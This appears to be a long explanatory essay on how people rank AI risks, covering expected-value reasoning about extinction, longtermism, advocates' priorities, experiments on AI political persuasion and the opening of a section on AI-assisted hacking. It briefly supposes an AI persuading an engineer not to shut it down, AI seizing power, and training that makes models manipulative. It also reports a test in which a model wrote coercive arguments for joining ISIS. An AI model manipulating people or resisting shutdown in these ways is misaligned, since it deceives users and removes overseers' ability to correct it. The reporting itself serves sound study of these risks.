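Many people reject the idea that one should always choose the option with the best expected outcome. Häggström (2025) discusses this objection in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, although he is an x-risk advocate who puts the current danger well into double-digit percentages. If a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, releasing it kills 8,000 people in expectation. He thinks that figure deserves serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast harms leads to strange conclusions. The best-known example is Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God.

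Counting future people makes the problem worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, so a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. Under some of his larger estimates, which allow for space colonies or digital minds, even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ means an expected loss of trillions. By that reasoning, even crossing the street would be too dangerous, because any ordinary act has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in disaster. The totals also depend on how one estimates the future population. In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, a podcast interview with the philosopher David Thorstad, the hosts ask whether to start from what the universe could theoretically hold or from ordinary population forecasts.

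The objection to relying on expected value is strong when probabilities are tiny, but it is weak if the chance of extinction really is 10%. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Most people would refuse without doing any arithmetic. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. Even someone who distrusts expected value altogether could object to imposing that risk without asking.

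People who take extinction seriously also disagree about how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed calling the highest acceptable probability one's "Faust parameter", and put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. The Center for AI Safety suggests keeping the risk below 0.001% a century, which is 2,000 times stricter. Even at that level, the expected toll is 80,000 deaths, more than from the grid attack. Häggström adds that nobody should apply a limit like Aaronson's to each new model, because if every release carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be gone after 35 of them.

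### Ranking extinction first without longtermism

*Longtermism* is the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority. Strong longtermism makes it the top priority. Critics sometimes treat fear of AI as a product of longtermism, and conclude that anyone who rejects longtermism can ignore the fear.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) that people rarely need long-termist philosophy to care about existential risk. He cited a forecast by Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On those dates, anyone under about fifty had reason to worry that AI might kill them and everyone they know, and would want to prevent that even without a theory about the distant future.

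Alexander constructed a case where longtermism changes the decision. Suppose you could either lift 1 billion people out of poverty for certain, or prevent a nuclear war that had a 1% chance of killing 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each choice is worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only living people has no reason to prefer either. A longtermist would prevent the war for the sake of everyone who might be born later. But Alexander had to invent the certain cure for poverty to make the options equal, and he doubted that real choices look like this.

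The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped to coin the term longtermism, replied under Alexander's post that any agreement between the two groups is fragile. If AI progress slowed and the danger receded, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives might leave. They would also have less reason to care about a future in which everyone survived but lived permanently under bad values. He also worried that some people who care only about the present generation would want AI to advance faster, because they might accept a small risk of extinction in exchange for a cure for ageing.

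Concern for future generations makes little difference to whether people rank extinction as the worst harm, but it greatly affects how long they should be willing to delay AI to avoid it. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of humanity, die each year. If advanced AI could prevent nearly all of those deaths, which is a very large assumption, someone who counted only people alive today might accept up to about 0.75 percentage points of extra extinction risk to get it a year sooner. Someone who also counted future generations would accept almost no extra risk.

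Another reader replied to MacAskill that people must accept the arguments about AI risk before they will work on it, and that once they do, longtermism hardly matters. Neel Nanda, for example, was sceptical of longtermism when he began looking into AI safety, decided that the technology threatened people alive today, and now leads a research team at Google DeepMind that studies how models work internally. Häggström likes much about longtermism but now considers it an impractical detour when arguing for action on AI. The ranking at 80,000 Hours depends at least as much on its forecast about AI as on its philosophy. It still thinks future generations matter, but says that if transformative AI could arrive by 2030, AI and pandemics would plausibly top its list even if it set future generations aside. If it also gave up its belief in fast, transformative AI and its focus on catastrophes, global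 health and factory farming would move up.

### What the advocates put first

The two open letters of 2023 differed in the harms they named. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) warned of both everyday harms and the end of human control. The one-sentence statement in Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named only extinction, which it compared to pandemics and nuclear war. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement's preamble said that people were already discussing many urgent risks from AI but found it hard to speak up about the most severe ones.

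Hinton and Bengio signed the second letter and co-wrote *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which appeared that October. Two years later both backed the petition against superintelligence, which is published with an explanation as the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). Amodei set out his own view of the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. Connor Leahy, who signed the pause letter as head of the AI company Conjecture, gave his view to a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose proceedings are on openparliament.ca.

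| Document | Harms, in the order given | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, job loss, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control of civilisation | Nobody can understand, predict or reliably control the most powerful systems |
| Center for AI Safety, one-sentence statement, May 2023 | Extinction | It belongs with pandemics and nuclear war |
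| Center for AI Safety, list of risks, 2023 | Malicious use, AI races, accidents inside organisations, rogue AI | One person with a powerful technology can do great harm, and competition discourages caution |
| Hinton, Bengio and others, *Managing AI Risks*, October 2023 | Irreversible loss of control, with present harms needing attention too | Other harms could escalate quickly once people lose control |
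| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Economic obsolescence and disempowerment, loss of freedom and control, national security, extinction | Leading companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI seizing power, biological weapons, autocratic repression | Extremely powerful AI could be one or two years away |
| 80,000 Hours, problem list, 2026 | AI that seeks power, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics | Scale, neglectedness and solvability |
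| Leahy, parliamentary testimony | Superintelligence | It is the most acute risk, and the technology has unprecedented power |

The pause letter's questions about propaganda and jobs lead up to the one about losing control of civilisation, and the explanation of the 2025 statement builds up to extinction in the same way, so the order of harms in each is not necessarily a ranking. The letter's demands are better evidence of its writers' priorities. The six-month pause would have done nothing about propaganda from models already on sale, but the writers also asked for ways to label AI-generated material, rules that make companies liable for harm, and well-funded institutions to deal with economic and political disruption.

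The Center for AI Safety comes closest to putting misuse first. When it released its statement, its director, Dan Hendrycks, emailed CBS a list of ways AI could cause disaster. Bova (2023) reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that the list included biological weapons deadlier than natural pandemics. Misuse requires fewer assumptions than a takeover because the motive comes from a human attacker rather than the AI system. This makes it easier to explain to a sceptic, which may be part of why it comes first.

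Leahy and 80,000 Hours rank AI takeover first. Leahy told the committee that governments should not repeat the mistakes they made with social media, but he named superintelligence as the most pressing danger. 80,000 Hours describes loss of control as the least understood risk and perhaps the greatest, because it could permanently disempower humanity. However, it calls its top three problems "nearly tied" and is "pretty sure" that some of its ordering is wrong. The same three problems topped the version of the list that Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted in January, where engineered pandemics ranked third.

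Concentration of power has risen most in these rankings. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains why the group added power grabs near the top. A company or government could secretly train AI systems to serve its own interests, then place them throughout the economy and the army. A dictator needs soldiers willing to obey, but might need very few if machines did the fighting. The group thought working on this problem might be even more important than working on AI takeover because so few people worked on it, though it was unsure how likely or severe the problem would be.

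The risk of people using AI to grab power also complicates the case for alignment research. An AI system that reliably does what its owner wants is less likely to seize power itself, but more useful to an owner who wants to take over a country. Someone who ranks both dangers highly has to ask who will control an aligned system as well as whether anyone can build one.

Amodei gives a similar ranking to the danger of people using AI to gain or keep power. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarised his essay as a warning about AI seizing power, autocracies using it for repression and individuals making biological weapons. In passages quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies me" and named China's government as a particular concern. He called AI companies the "next tier of risk" because they have the data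 centres, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users. He admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one.

Amodei's sense of urgency changed faster than his list of harms. In January he wanted limited rules and thought stronger action would need better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". By June he wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and that frontier models, like aircraft, should pass technical tests. In September he called for a slowdown.

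### Near-term harms as steps and as common ground

Some advocates include present harms mainly because they could lead to something worse. The Center for AI Safety argues that mass surveillance could eventually make a totalitarian government impossible to remove, and that persuasive AI could stop people from acting together against other dangers. The Center also considers surveillance harmful in itself, but ranks it largely by what it might lead to. *Managing AI Risks* treats present and future harms more evenly. It says the choice between them is not "either/or" because the two often share causes and remedies.

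Naming many harms also makes it easier to build a coalition. The 2025 statement gives a trade unionist, a civil libertarian and a general each a reason to sign without having to believe in extinction risk. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that not every signatory of the pause letter agreed with it completely. Marcus signed it, but he rejects the prospect of extinction by 2030. This doesn't prove that the organisers listed job loss as a tactic, since people can worry about both jobs and extinction.

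Campaigners had practical reasons to broaden their appeal. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill cited a message test by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which people ranked AI last among about ten dangers that government should prepare for. He cautioned that this didn't show much, and people may answer differently after the events of 2026. He also warned campaigners against winning support for a means instead of the goal they care about. For example, urging people to eat less meat for their health may move them from beef to chicken, which does nothing for the animals. Similarly, an ally who joins to protect jobs may leave once a government promises retraining, even if the danger of losing control of AI hasn't fallen.

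### AI researchers at large

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and published the results in January 2024. Most of them had no particular connection to x-risk advocacy, and they ranked the dangers differently. The survey asked which scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, was chosen by 86%, and the manipulation of public opinion by 79%. Authoritarian control of populations and dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, were each chosen by 73%, and worsening economic inequality by 71%.

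The median researcher in the same survey gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-term outcome, such as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, depending on the question's wording. That range supports Hinton's remark about guesses, because a real belief about the future should not change so much with the wording.

A researcher can consistently hold both views. False information was already spreading in 2023, so nearly everyone could agree that it deserved concern, while a 5% chance of extinction is easy to dismiss as unlikely. Ranking the scenarios by probability times deaths would reverse the order, but respondents rated how much concern each scenario deserved and decided for themselves what that meant. They also answered before reasoning models and the break-in at Hugging Face, so the results show how researchers felt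 in the first year after ChatGPT and are a poor guide to their current fears.

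## Mass persuasion

*Mass persuasion* means using AI to change the beliefs or behaviour of very many people, through tailored messages or conversation. It includes the manipulation of public opinion that worried so many of those researchers. A political party might run a chatbot that argues with a million voters at once, or the owner of a companion app might use it to gradually shift users towards his own politics. Experiments now show that AI models can change minds better than expert humans. It is much less certain that they can reach enough people, for long enough, to swing an election.

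### Why some advocates rank it high

Kokotajlo (2020) made an early case for concern in *Persuasion Tools*. His examples included news feed algorithms, chatbots, and a "coach" that would read someone's past messages and suggest how to win them over. He argued that human persuaders never have enough data to perfect a complicated strategy, but a system with access to millions of conversations could learn what usually works on a particular kind of person. He expected political and religious movements to use such tools on their own members as well as on outsiders, making everyone's beliefs harder to shift.

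Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve gradually rather than in a sudden jump. He thought defences would improve too, and that society would become somewhat worse at reasoning together but would not be driven insane by AI. Even a modest decline worried him, because it would come just as people needed to notice and solve the problem of dangerous AI. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion would turn out to matter more than alignment.

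Evolution gives us a reason to doubt that mass persuasion is easy. Our ancestors would have fared badly if any stranger could have talked them into anything, so people probably resist short approaches from sources they have no reason to trust. Friends and partners have much more influence, partly because they spend so much time with us. Nobody could supply that much time cheaply before AI companions, tutors and assistants. Training may also favour persuasion over truth, because any user can report whether an answer convinced them, but it may take an expert to judge whether it was right. A model that learns from users' ratings could therefore become manipulative even if its developer never wanted that. Some people in alignment research who take this argument seriously still consider the danger about a tenth as large as the more familiar one of AI seizing power.

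In the best-known prediction on the subject, Sam Altman wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces his post. If he was right, society will face very persuasive AI before most of the other dangers that x-risk advocates describe.

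These arguments cover three separate threats:

- People may use AI to persuade others, as a party, a government or a fraudster might.
- AI systems may persuade people for ends of their own, for instance by convincing an engineer not to shut them down.
- The information that everyone relies on may decay until people can no longer agree on basic facts, even if nobody intends it.

An election campaign has to shift many people's views slightly, whereas a misaligned AI system might only need to strongly influence a few people, such as the staff who check its work. Almost all the experiments so far concern people's use of AI, so evidence that chatbots can't swing elections would tell us little about whether a misaligned system could win over a safety team. Trust in information could also decay without anyone being persuaded of a falsehood, since a flood of plausible falsehoods may lead people to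 trust nothing.

### Making and tailoring the message

Political scientists distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that most research on AI persuasion tests only acceptance, because the participants have already agreed to read the message. A real campaign has to make a message, fit it to its audience and get people to read it. The readers then have to change their minds, stay convinced until it matters, and act.

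Writing the messages is the easy part of mass persuasion. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that influencing other people's beliefs is one of the main functions of language, so a model that learns from hundreds of billions of words has seen many examples of persuasion. Developers train models to refuse some requests, but the refusals are unreliable. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* describes a test of whether models will attempt harmful persuasion, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced empathetic and coercive arguments for joining the terrorist group ISIS. The test did not measure whether those arguments would convince anyone.

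Refusals do even less to stop someone who can download a model and retrain it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) took a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and used a second model to pick the most promising of at least twelve possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect on people's opinions from about 6 percentage points to about 9, matching a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A group that can't afford a frontier model can therefore still build a persuasive chatbot.

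Many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each reader. The best support for this fear is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people were assigned to short debates on social and political questions against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that a participant would move towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage over human opponents was too small to distinguish from chance. Human debaters did no better with the details than without them.

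The 81% is a rough estimate, with a plausible range of 26% to 161%, and larger experiments found much smaller effects. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailored conversations were on average 0.43 points more persuasive than untailored ones, and no more than one point more persuasive with any of the three tailoring methods they used. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

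The results may differ because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only a sentence or two at each stage, and knowing the reader may help more when there is little room for evidence. But the larger study deserves more weight, and it suggests that a campaign without personal data would be almost as persuasive as one with it.

### Reaching people

The process is much more likely to fail when a campaign tries to get people's attention. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota between late June and mid-July 2026. They offered money for completing weekly surveys and using an AI platform, and 4,423 people enrolled, or about one in 1,100. A political party would have other ways to advertise a chatbot, but it would probably not pay people to use it.

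Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, so the companies that run them already have an audience. Politics is a regular but small part of those conversations, and mostly a practical one, according to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Users usually bring it up themselves as a task, rather than coming across it as they would in a social media feed. If someone asks for help understanding a ballot measure, a slanted answer could influence them. But only the company that controls the chatbot, or someone who has tampered with it, can slant the answers.

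Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, after accounting for the difficulty of reaching people, compared with $100 by ordinary campaign methods. At those rates, winning over 50,000 voters would cost $2.4 million to $3.7 million instead of $5 million. The saving is useful but would hardly transform campaigning, and the researchers found that campaigns could expand their ordinary methods far more easily than chatbot persuasion.

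The estimate rests on two Anthropic models from 2024 and early 2025, which were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. If a newer model were twice as persuasive and cost the same to put in front of people, the estimated cost would fall to between $24 and $37. But better arguments would not persuade voters who never open the chat.

### Changing beliefs

Talking to a chatbot can change people's opinions by a surprising amount. In 2025 experiments published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The conversations averaged nine minutes and covered 707 issues, from healthcare to immigration.

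The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than through a 200-word written message. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

In the same experiments, persuasive ability rose smoothly and rather slowly with scale, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. But two versions of GPT-4o, probably of the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. A company could therefore produce a jump in persuasive ability without building a larger model, and people who tracked only computing power would have no warning.

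Voters' views of politicians are harder to change than their views of policies. Two months before the 2024 US election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). According to AIhub, pro-Harris chats about policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while pro-Trump ones moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar chats in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they had already heard so much about both candidates.

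AIhub describes the 3.9-point shift as about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Chen and colleagues found no such advantage when they tested chatbots and advertisements side by side. Their comparison is fairer because it used the same questions and the same pool of participants. But it concerned policies, so it doesn't rule out a larger advantage for chatbots in arguments about candidates.

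Until 2026 it was also unclear how models would do against skilled persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with five groups of human persuaders. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, voted on which policies to argue about, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win a £1,000 prize. The participants did not learn whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

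The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. They beat professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, by 5.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. These debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

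The models' persuasive advantage over the coached debaters disappeared completely when they had to write short messages at human speed. Without that limit, a model wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims was a very good predictor of persuasion.

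Altman's prediction has therefore come true for text conversations between strangers, though in a less alarming way than "superhuman persuasion" suggests. The models seem to be more persuasive mainly because they supply more information than a person can type, so the gap might be smaller in speech. The results give no evidence of wording that people can't resist.

### The cost in accuracy

A model that has to make dozens of claims will get some wrong. In the 2025 experiments, about 81% of claims were accurate overall. The most effective of eight strategies was to tell the model to rely on facts and evidence, but when the researchers did this with the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive set-ups, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

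The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. Lin and colleagues also found inaccurate claims, even though they had told their models to stay factual. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both studies by two political scientists, notes that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country.

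People are poor at catching these errors. In the 2026 trial, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the participant felt their partner had lied. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend on whoever builds and deploys the models. They also note that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, so a careful developer could leave voters better informed than an ordinary campaign does. Developers could also spread many falsehoods through carelessness, which would further degrade shared information even if it changed no election result.

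Telling people that they are talking to an AI does little to protect them from persuasion. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot introduce itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and it was equally persuasive to both groups. Suspicion of the chatbot's motives protects people more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Such suspicion can help people resist propaganda, but it can also make them less receptive to accurate information.

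### How long the change lasts

Most of the effect wears off within months. Four experiments went back to their participants.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, immigration policy | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, GPT-4o | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, US candidates | One month | About a third |
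| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI persuaders | Five to ten months | 14% |
| The same trial, human persuaders | Five to ten months | 5%, too little to tell from zero |

In the 2026 trial, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The remaining effect is small, but it is remarkable that a single chat with a stranger, typically 14 minutes long, had any measurable effect so much later. Its persistence also makes it less likely that participants were only being polite to the researchers when they said they had changed their minds.

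A campaign can get around the fading of persuasive effects by talking to people just before they vote. Anyone who wants to change a country's values has to keep persuading people for years. AI companions and assistants raise fears because repeated conversations might sustain the effect or add to it. The 2026 field experiment is the most direct test of this so far. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, so anyone who met the target every week had at least 80. According to the study's title, eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect on their political views.

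This is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily steer its users in passing, but weaker evidence about companion chatbots. Eight weeks is short compared with a friendship, and people who are paid to use a platform may never grow attached to it. If persuasion depends on making many claims, it is also harder to do covertly, because a chatbot can hardly make 37 political claims without users noticing that it is trying to persuade them.

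### From belief to action

Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change their vote or lead them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured action using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted only participants who went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and finished signing. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other.

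The methods that changed opinions most were not the most effective at getting people to act. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support for a petition was not significantly correlated with the effect on signing it. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies, including emotional appeals and help with planning when to act, raised it by 23.7 points.

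Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Lin and colleagues found something similar in the United States. A chat in favour of a candidate made that candidate's supporters rate themselves two to three points more likely to vote, on a 100-point scale, but did not significantly change how likely the other side's supporters were to vote. An AI campaign might therefore do more by getting its own side to vote than by winning new supporters, and opinion surveys would not detect the extra turnout.

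The effect of persuasion on people's actions can also fade. In the 2026 trial against professional canvassers, participants could donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus are also much easier than changing one's vote.

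### One effect in votes

The number of extra votes that a chatbot wins is roughly

extra votes = voters × share who talk to it × effect on vote choice × share of the effect that lasts

In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.13 percentage points after a chat in her favour. If a campaign invited all 5 million voters in a state to talk to such a chatbot on the eve of the election, and they accepted at the same rate as the voters in the 2026 field experiment (0.089%), about 4,450 people would take part and the campaign would gain about 95 votes. If the conversations took place a month earlier and a third of the effect survived, the campaign would gain about 32 votes.

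If the campaign somehow got 10% of voters to take part, it would gain about 10,650 votes from conversations on the eve of the election, or 3,550 from conversations a month before. If the effect were as large as in Canada, where the share intending to vote for Mark Carney rose by 5 points, half a million eve-of-election conversations would gain about 25,000 votes. At the American eve-of-election rate, the campaign would need to talk to 2.35 million people, almost half of all voters, to gain 50,000 votes, or 1% of the electorate.

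These figures probably overstate the effect, because they count what people tell a researcher as a vote and assume that people who agree to chat are typical. Even so, a small effect can decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. At the American rate, about 25,000 conversations would produce that many votes. But a would-be manipulator can't know beforehand which state will be that close.

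The calculation also leaves out the other side's chatbots. If both sides have equally good ones, much of the effect cancels out, as it does with advertising. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then shift to the companies that supply the models, which decide what positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local campaigners against richer opponents. The outcome depends a good deal on who has access to the best models.

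### What has happened in elections

Before the 2024 elections, many people expected a flood of convincing AI fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI-made political content that the magazine *Wired* had collected from around the world that year. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate their own speeches. Most of the deceptive items would have been cheap to make without AI, by editing a video or hiring an actor. They concluded that political misinformation depends more on demand for it than on how easy it is to produce.

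A collection of known cases is bound to miss manipulation that nobody noticed. Most of the 78 cases were also images, recordings or videos, so they are weak evidence about conversations, which were more persuasive than written messages in the later experiments. But the count supports the pair's claim that the predicted manipulation had not happened, and the *International AI Safety Report* reached a compatible view in February 2026. It found that, in experiments, AI-generated content could change beliefs as effectively as human writing, and that real-world manipulation was documented but not yet widespread.

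Foreign governments use generative AI in influence campaigns. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts connected with Russian and Iranian campaigns. The Russian operators had set up a sham research centre in Latin America, apparently without the knowledge of its local staff, and had used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents. Some of their stories spread widely enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, but few people seemed to notice their AI-written social media comments.

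The most effective parts of both campaigns used an old method of reaching people, borrowing the credibility of an institution or a newspaper. AI made the material cheaper to produce, but the operators still needed someone to publish it. The experiments also suggest that attention is scarcer than good arguments.

Groups of AI agents might change that. In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in *Science* about "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate with each other and adapt to people's reactions. Such accounts could join communities where people already talk, without having to invite anyone to a chat. They could also influence people without winning an argument, by making a fringe opinion look common.

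The warning is a forecast, and the campaigns that OpenAI exposed were much cruder than what it predicts. But the attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can work together for days. Websites can respond by checking that their users are people, and they will have more reason to do so as agents improve.

There is still little evidence from the 2026 elections. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. One of their sources is a case study of Wisconsin's Supreme Court election, written by Convos, a company with an interest in showing that the method works. Texting partly solves the problem of reach, because the campaign starts the conversation and the voter only has to reply. The eight-week experiment ended before the November midterms and measured political views rather than votes, so it can't show whether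 these campaigns changed any election results.

### How institutions treat the risk

OpenAI used to track persuasion alongside dangers such as biological weapons, and rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for persuasion. Chen and colleagues criticised that rating because it relied mainly on how persuasive people thought a message was, which is a poor guide to whether the message changes anyone's mind.

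In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. The company said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

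Because persuasive effects mostly fade within a year, people can recover from them, which gives OpenAI some support on the last of these tests. But an election result stays in force for years after voters have changed their minds back. OpenAI also made the decision before the 2026 trials, when there was less reason to think that a model could outdo professional persuaders.

Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its own safety framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. Dawn Bloxwich, who works on responsible development at the company, has said that the same ability can do good, such as by helping people give up bad habits. Developers therefore can't simply remove it through training, and have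 to judge when influence becomes harmful.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. The others are loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code says manipulation could undermine democracy and fundamental rights, especially over long conversations in which people can't tell that someone is influencing them.

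The code covers attempts to influence important decision-makers as well as large populations. The experiments were narrower, and their participants were mostly paid volunteers with little at stake. No experiment tested whether a model could win over a minister, or an engineer with the power to shut it down, during months of working together.

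## Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Many x-risk advocates and AI companies put cyberattacks and biological weapons first among near-term harms, mainly because a handful of people could use them to harm millions. A computer worm or a contagious virus spreads from victim to victim without further effort from whoever released it, whereas a party that wants to persuade a million voters has to get a million people to listen.

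Such harm can also come too fast for institutions to react. NotPetya, malicious code that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, disrupted companies around the world within hours and did about $10 billion of damage. A new disease might spread for weeks before doctors recognised it. Job losses, by contrast, would build up over years, which would give governments time to offer training or benefits.

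Before releasing a model, developers can also test whether it can break into a network or coach a beginner in a laboratory, and hold it back if the results worry them. Nobody has a comparable test for the concentration of power. Having such tests makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easy to write into a company's safety rules, but people skew their priorities if they neglect other dangers just because those are hard to measure. The tests for hacking are much more realistic than those for biology, because a model can attack a close copy of a company network, while researchers can't responsibly ask volunteers to build a biological weapon.

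### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

An attacker needs two skills. *Vulnerability discovery* means finding a weakness in software, such as a place where a program accepts more data than it has room for. *Exploit development* means turning a known weakness into an attack that crashes the program or takes control of it. Anthropic claimed a leap in both when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. At the same time, it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in credits to find and repair flaws in important software.

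Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives good support to the claim about exploits. It merges about fifteen security benchmarks into a hacking version of Epoch's index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

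A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had used public data and reached a very different result. It fitted a separate trend to each security test, measured how far Mythos Preview was ahead of each trend, and took the median. The median lead was 0.75 months, or 2.6 months at the optimistic end of the range, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better.

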